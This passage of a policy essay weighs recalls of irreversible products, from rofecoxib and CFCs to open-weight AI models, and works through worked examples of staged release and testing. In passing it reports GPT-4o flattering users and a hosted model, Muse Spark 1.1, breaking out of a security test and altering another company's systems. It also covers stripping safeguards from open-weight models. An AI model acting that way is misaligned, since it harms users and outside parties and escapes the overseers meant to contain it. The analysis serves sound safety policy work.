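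Casper and colleagues report that filtering can remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but does little to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also report that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filter could make a model useless to both. A filtered model may also be able to use dangerous information it never learned if someone gives it a document containing that information.

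Safeguards added after training have lasted less well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that even the leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In one experiment, by contrast, filtering the training data produced a model that withstood up to 10,000 steps. Some researchers hope to store dangerous abilities in separate parts of a model that the developer could leave out of the published version, but they have shown this only on a small scale.

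A developer also needs to know how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. In a full-access audit, testers work directly with the weights and try to find the most harmful things the model can do. Testers who can only ask it questions may see just the protected version. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. It trained versions for biological and cyber misuse, and these still did worse than o3, one of its hosted models. The UK AI Security Institute rates full-access audits and data filtering among the most important measures available. But an audit shows only what its testers managed in a few weeks or months, and outsiders can keep trying for years.

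The developer can also offer a model on its own servers first, while withdrawal is still possible. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, approved security partners tested the model before other customers could use it, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

A hosted trial could reveal a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but it reveals less about deliberate misuse. Suppose 30,000 customers try a hosted model and none uses it to do serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, or 100 of the first million people to download it. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because customers who know that the developer is watching are not a fair sample of the people who will use the model in private.

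### American and European policy in late 2026

No US federal law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights. The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but MacCarthy wrote in August that it apparently excluded open-weight models. The administration has disclosed little about the review, so its exact scope is uncertain. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models to retaliate for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. The chip maker Nvidia helped lead a campaign against such measures, and according to Buytaert, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights.

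MacCarthy agrees that banning all open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that broke out of a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. If that version had the same fault, Meta could not correct it after publishing the weights.

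The EU regulates open-weight models through its AI Act. The Act exempts developers who publish under a free and open licence from some of the usual paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and Özcan and colleagues note that it therefore emphasises safeguards and documentation before release. If the European Commission asked a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer could not retrieve copies from private computers.

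Someone who alters a model can become its legal provider in the EU, with duties of their own, if the change significantly affects what the model can do or the risks it poses. Under the Commission's guidelines, a rough test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Stripping out a model's safeguards takes far less, so the people who uploaded most of the 6,500 stripped models to Hugging Face would not count as providers by this test.

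## How the cases compare, and what an irreversible release changes

Nobody can gather up the copies of an open-weight model, so recalling one fails however quickly people notice the harm. The other recalls fell short on different conditions, and none of the eight cases met all seven conditions for a recall that works. In the table, "slow" means a condition held only after months or years, and a dash means it did not apply or nobody could tell.

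| Case | Harm noticed | Traced to the product | Power and will to act | Units found | Units removed or fixed | Harm stops with removal | Users can manage without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | Yes | Slow | Slow | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Air bags and infant sleepers | Slow | Slow | Slow | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Defibrillator leads | Yes | Yes | Slow | Yes | No | Yes | No |
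| CFCs | Slow | Yes | Slow | No | No | No | Yes |
| StarLink maize | — | — | Yes | Partly | Slow | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Claude at the Pentagon | — | — | Yes | Slow | Slow | — | Partly |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of these marks are debatable, but changing a few of them would not alter the pattern. The step that failed most often was removing or fixing the units. It went smoothly only for rofecoxib, which patients used up, and GPT-4o, which ran on servers that OpenAI controlled.

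Decisions were slow or reluctant in five of the eight cases. In the other three, people with the power to act did so promptly. Two of those three involved no confirmed harm, but in one StarLink was in food illegally, and in the other the defense secretary had fallen out with a supplier. In the third, any user of GPT-4o could see the flattery. Decisions took far longer when the evidence was a gap between two failure rates, or when people could still argue about naproxen.

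Noticing a harm, tracing it and acting on it depend mostly on people. Better reporting rules or a bolder regulator can speed them up even after a product is on sale. The other four conditions depend mostly on the product, so a regulator can assess them before release without knowing what the harm will be. In 2004, for example, any heart surgeon could have predicted that a faulty lead would be hard to extract. Dependence is the main exception, because it grows after release.

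A slow decision also does more damage when the units can't be retrieved. Each extra year of rofecoxib sales harmed people who took the drug around that time, whereas the CFCs produced in an extra year will still be thinning the ozone layer a century later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become visible only when people have put a technology to wide use and built it into their economic and social life, and that wide use also makes the technology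 hard to change.

Collingridge thought societies could still control technology, and that they should prefer technologies whose faults they can find quickly and correct cheaply. Such technologies have low fixed costs, come in many small units instead of a few huge ones, and leave alternatives available. He studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which all needed long lead times, a great deal of capital and specialised infrastructure. Such projects can be cheaper per unit if everything goes well, but mistakes are very expensive.

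He also described how dependence can create its own justification. Electricity planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows. This makes the planners' forecast look correct and any cutback look reckless.

Loss of skill can create a similar trap. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who do a task either by themselves or with AI. They tend to copy whoever is doing better, and their own skill improves with practice and fades when they rely on AI. A temporary fall in the price of AI can then have a permanent effect, because more people switch to AI, their skills decline, and they are no longer good enough to switch back when the old price returns. Two populations with the same average skill and the same number of AI users can also end up in opposite states,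 depending on whether the experts are among the users. These results come from equations and simulations, so they show how such a trap could arise, but not how common it is.

The dilemma is much milder for some products than for others. Regulators learned about rofecoxib's risks late, but they could still control it easily because patients could change painkillers. Collingridge's critics also say that he drew too sharp a line between early and late, and that people can often steer a technology while it is still developing. This is especially true of products that can be released gradually.

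### The value of waiting

Economists had already found a way to measure the value of being able to change course. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of natural areas, such as a redwood forest that a logging company could clear. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

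The reason is that someone who waits can act on what they learn. If the forest turns out to be precious, they can keep it, and if it turns out to be ordinary, they can still clear it. Someone who clears it today has lost the forest in either case. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for government economists, explains that this extra value of waiting exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to undo and there is something to learn in the meantime.

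The same reasoning applies to releasing a product. Suppose a company could sell a product for two periods of equal length. If the product is safe, society gains 1 in each period. If it is harmful, society loses 15 in each period. The chance that it is harmful is 5%, and one period of general use will settle the question. One period of sales, before anyone knows the answer, is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = 0.20

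This is positive, so a simple calculation favours release. But the second period's value depends on what people can do with the answer.

| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, full recall if harmful | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Release to everyone, no recall possible | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Wait, and testing reveals the truth | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wait, and testing reveals nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

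With a full recall, society keeps the product in the second period only if it is safe, which is worth 0.95 × 1. Without one, the harm continues even though everyone now knows about it. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but avoids all the harm if testing works.

Most recalls are neither perfect nor useless. If a recall removes a share r of the harm in the second period, then

value of releasing now = 0.40 + 0.75r

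This is more than 0.95, the value of waiting for a reliable test, only if r is above about 73%. A recall that reached 6% of units, the American rate for consumer goods already in people's homes, would fall far below that threshold if those units were typical. But r measures harm, not units. It can be higher than the correction rate if owners have thrown away most of the uncorrected products, or lower than the completion rate if the most dangerous cars stay on the road.

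The 73% also depends on the size of the harm. If a harmful product caused less than 9.5 in harm per period instead of 15, releasing it immediately would be better than waiting, even with no recall. If it caused more than 19, waiting would be better even with a perfect recall, because the expected harm in the first period alone would outweigh the benefit. The effectiveness of a recall changes the decision only between those two figures. For a harm as large as a pandemic, even an excellent recall can't adequately replace a test that works.

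The example also shows how much a recall system is worth. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes paying a premium to keep options open while information comes in. In the example, making an unrecallable product fully recallable raises the value of the best plan from 0.95 to 1.15, so society should be willing to pay up to 0.20 for that change. If no useful test existed and the only alternative was an immediate release to everyone, society should pay up to 0.75. These are the most it should spend on measures such as a register of owners or a second AI supplier.

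### Releasing in stages

A company can also release a product to a few people first. Suppose it sells an unrecallable product to 5% of users in the first period and to everyone else in the second, if it has proved safe. If it has not, the first 5% are stuck with it. The value is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 × 15 ≈ 0.92

A small first stage is worth more than twice as much as releasing the product to everyone at once, and nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test. It is still worth 0.92 if laboratory testing would reveal nothing. In that case, immediate release to everyone is worth 0.40, while waiting is worth only 0.20 because the company eventually takes the same gamble with one period fewer to benefit from it. A lack of good tests is therefore a reason not to simply wait, and a stronger reason to start small.

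This assumes that 5% of users are enough to reveal the harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes a less favourable assumption. In his model, the chance of spotting a harm equals the share of society that has adopted the technology, so a 5% stage has only a 5% chance of revealing it. If the first stage has size x, the value in the example becomes

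0.20x + 0.95 − 0.75 × (x² + 1 − x) = 0.20 + 0.95x − 0.75x²

The bracket covers the two ways a harmful product can do damage in the second period. With probability x, someone spots the harm, and only the share x who already have the product suffer. Otherwise, the company sells it to everyone. Releasing first to 5% of users is then worth only 0.25, less than releasing to everyone. The best first stage, about 63% of users, is still worth only 0.50.

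Which assumption fits depends on the kind of harm. If a product has a million potential users, a 5% stage reaches 50,000 people. A side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 would probably affect about five of them, and detecting it depends on whether anyone notices those cases, not on what share of society they make up. But some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a product. Gans points out that a social media algorithm may seem harmless at first and change people's behaviour more broadly later. Between these extremes, the 5% stage in the example is better than immediate release to everyone if it has more than about a 27% chance of revealing the harm.

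Gans therefore disagrees in part with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which recommends adopting such technologies slowly, industry by industry, and speeding up only once a disaster seems unlikely. In its model, some industries cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage grows with the technology's power, so a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans replies that if people can learn only through use, slow adoption also slows learning. When adoption is easy to reverse and use is the only way to learn, he favours adopting quickly, sometimes even at an expected loss in the first period.

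People learn about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. A million users in one year would not have revealed the cancers that took two decades to appear in the daughters of women given DES. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator about a technology that cannot be scaled back, and it may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set a ceiling on how widely the firm may deploy the technology at each date, and adjust the ceiling as evidence arrives. The firm may go more slowly, and if it does so because of private doubts, its caution protects everyone else too. No other rule guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much it discounts harm to others.

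A ceiling works only if the first stage stays small. Suppose an unrecallable product goes to 5% of users and then spreads to everyone by itself or through copying. The company learns in the first period that the product is harmful but can do nothing about it. The value falls to 0.21, about half the value of releasing to everyone at once, because society bears the full harm in the second period and has missed most of the benefit in the first. For a plant that spreads or a model that people can copy, the first stage has to take place somewhere the plant or model cannot escape from, such as a contained field or the developer's servers.

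### Delay has irreversible costs too

Waiting for more data can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die in the meantime. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that irreversible losses often lie on both sides of a decision. Money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions can't be recovered if the danger turns out to have been exaggerated, and replacing coal with nuclear power creates lasting risks of its own. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he objected to strong versions of the rule that society should forbid risky activities until someone proves them safe. He argued that because inaction is also risky, such a rule forbids everything and "leads in no directions at all".

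That is a good objection to treating every delay as safe, but the calculation above already includes the loss from delay, which is a whole period of benefits. If those benefits are large enough, waiting is the wrong choice. Suppose the safe product were a drug that benefited society by 2 per period instead of 1, because patients had no other treatment. Releasing it immediately with no recall would be worth 2.30, compared with 1.90 for waiting. This is why the FDA was right to create a faster route for AIDS drugs. Sunstein still thinks irreversible harms can deserve special attention, and that the lasting damage from climate change justifies the unrecoverable cost of cutting emissions.

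He also objects that almost everything is irreversible to some degree. Someone who plays tennis instead of working can't get the afternoon back, and a cleared forest may grow again if people spend enough time and money on it. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but not serious. A strict division between reversible and irreversible releases would therefore be arbitrary, but the calculation doesn't need one because r can take any value from zero to one. A regulator has to ask how much future harm a recall would prevent and what it would cost.

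Sunstein also points out that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that nothing else could make up for it, not just that it is permanent. A single number for harm cannot express this well. The same is true of a child's death, which regulators must still weigh against other things when they decide whether a product may stay on sale.

The most serious difficulty is that the probabilities are unknown. Nobody could have said in 1930 whether CFCs had a 5% chance of causing worldwide harm, and nobody can say it with confidence about a new AI model. But a regulator may not need an exact figure. In the example, releasing an unrecallable product beats waiting for a reliable test only if the chance of harm is below about 3.2%. A full recall roughly doubles that limit, to about 6.3%. Whether or not a recall is possible, a regulator who is sure that the risk is well under 3%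 can release the product, and one who is sure that it is well over 7% can wait. Waiting may also reveal the probabilities, as the OECD guide notes.

This is only a partial answer, because experts may honestly disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 20%. Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because they assume the regulator and the firm start with the same estimate of how likely the technology is to be good.

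There is also little evidence on how much the value of waiting changes real decisions. The OECD guide describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. For most products, a better estimate of how bad the harm could be is probably more useful than a more sophisticated calculation.

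Some economists would rely less on approval before release and more on making companies pay for harm afterwards. Gans concludes in separate work that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many situations. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its products and prepare for a recall. But this only works if victims can show which product hurt them and the company can pay, and a company may go bankrupt, as Takata did in 2017. Liability and recalls both work worst when harms are large, slow or untraceable.

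### How much testing each kind of release needs

Testing rarely reveals either everything or nothing. Suppose that one period of testing has a chance t of exposing a harmful product, and that the company releases the product if the tests find no harm. Waiting is then worth 0.20 + 0.75t, while releasing immediately is worth 0.40 + 0.75r. Waiting is better if

t > r + 0.27

A product that nobody can recall (r = 0) is therefore worth holding back even for a test that catches only 30% of harmful products. If a recall would remove half the harm, the test must catch at least 77% of them to justify the same delay. These figures apply only to the example, and a larger possible harm would justify waiting for weaker tests. But in general, the less harm a recall can remove, the more testing a product needs before release.

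Hosted AI models and ordinary pills need the least checking before release, provided that someone is monitoring the users and is willing to act. A check that takes a few days is still worth doing, since it delays the benefits very little. AI developers should concentrate on harms that rolling back the model would not undo, such as those caused by dangerous medical advice or an agent that deletes files.

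Companies that make cars or nursery goods can either test more or improve their recalls. For example, they could run ageing tests in realistic damp heat, or keep a reliable way of contacting current owners. If a company can't find later owners, it should test the product as thoroughly as one it could barely recall.

An implant recall mainly protects patients who have not yet had the operation. This favours a slow start, with close follow-up of the first few thousand patients, over a rapid launch that puts the device into hundreds of thousands of people before its failure rate is clear.

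For persistent chemicals, spreading organisms and open-weight models, r is close to zero, so most of the protection has to come before release. Regulators can start by testing for persistence and spread, which are often easier to measure than harm. Before anyone knows what a gas will do in the air, a chemist can estimate how long it will stay there. A long lifetime is reason enough to ask for stronger evidence of safety, because the effects of a mistake would last, even though it does not prove that the gas is dangerous.

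AI built into an institution is harder to classify, because r falls as people come to depend on it. A test result that justified using the AI in the first month is no longer enough by the fifth year, so the institution should demand more evidence each time it hands over more of the work.
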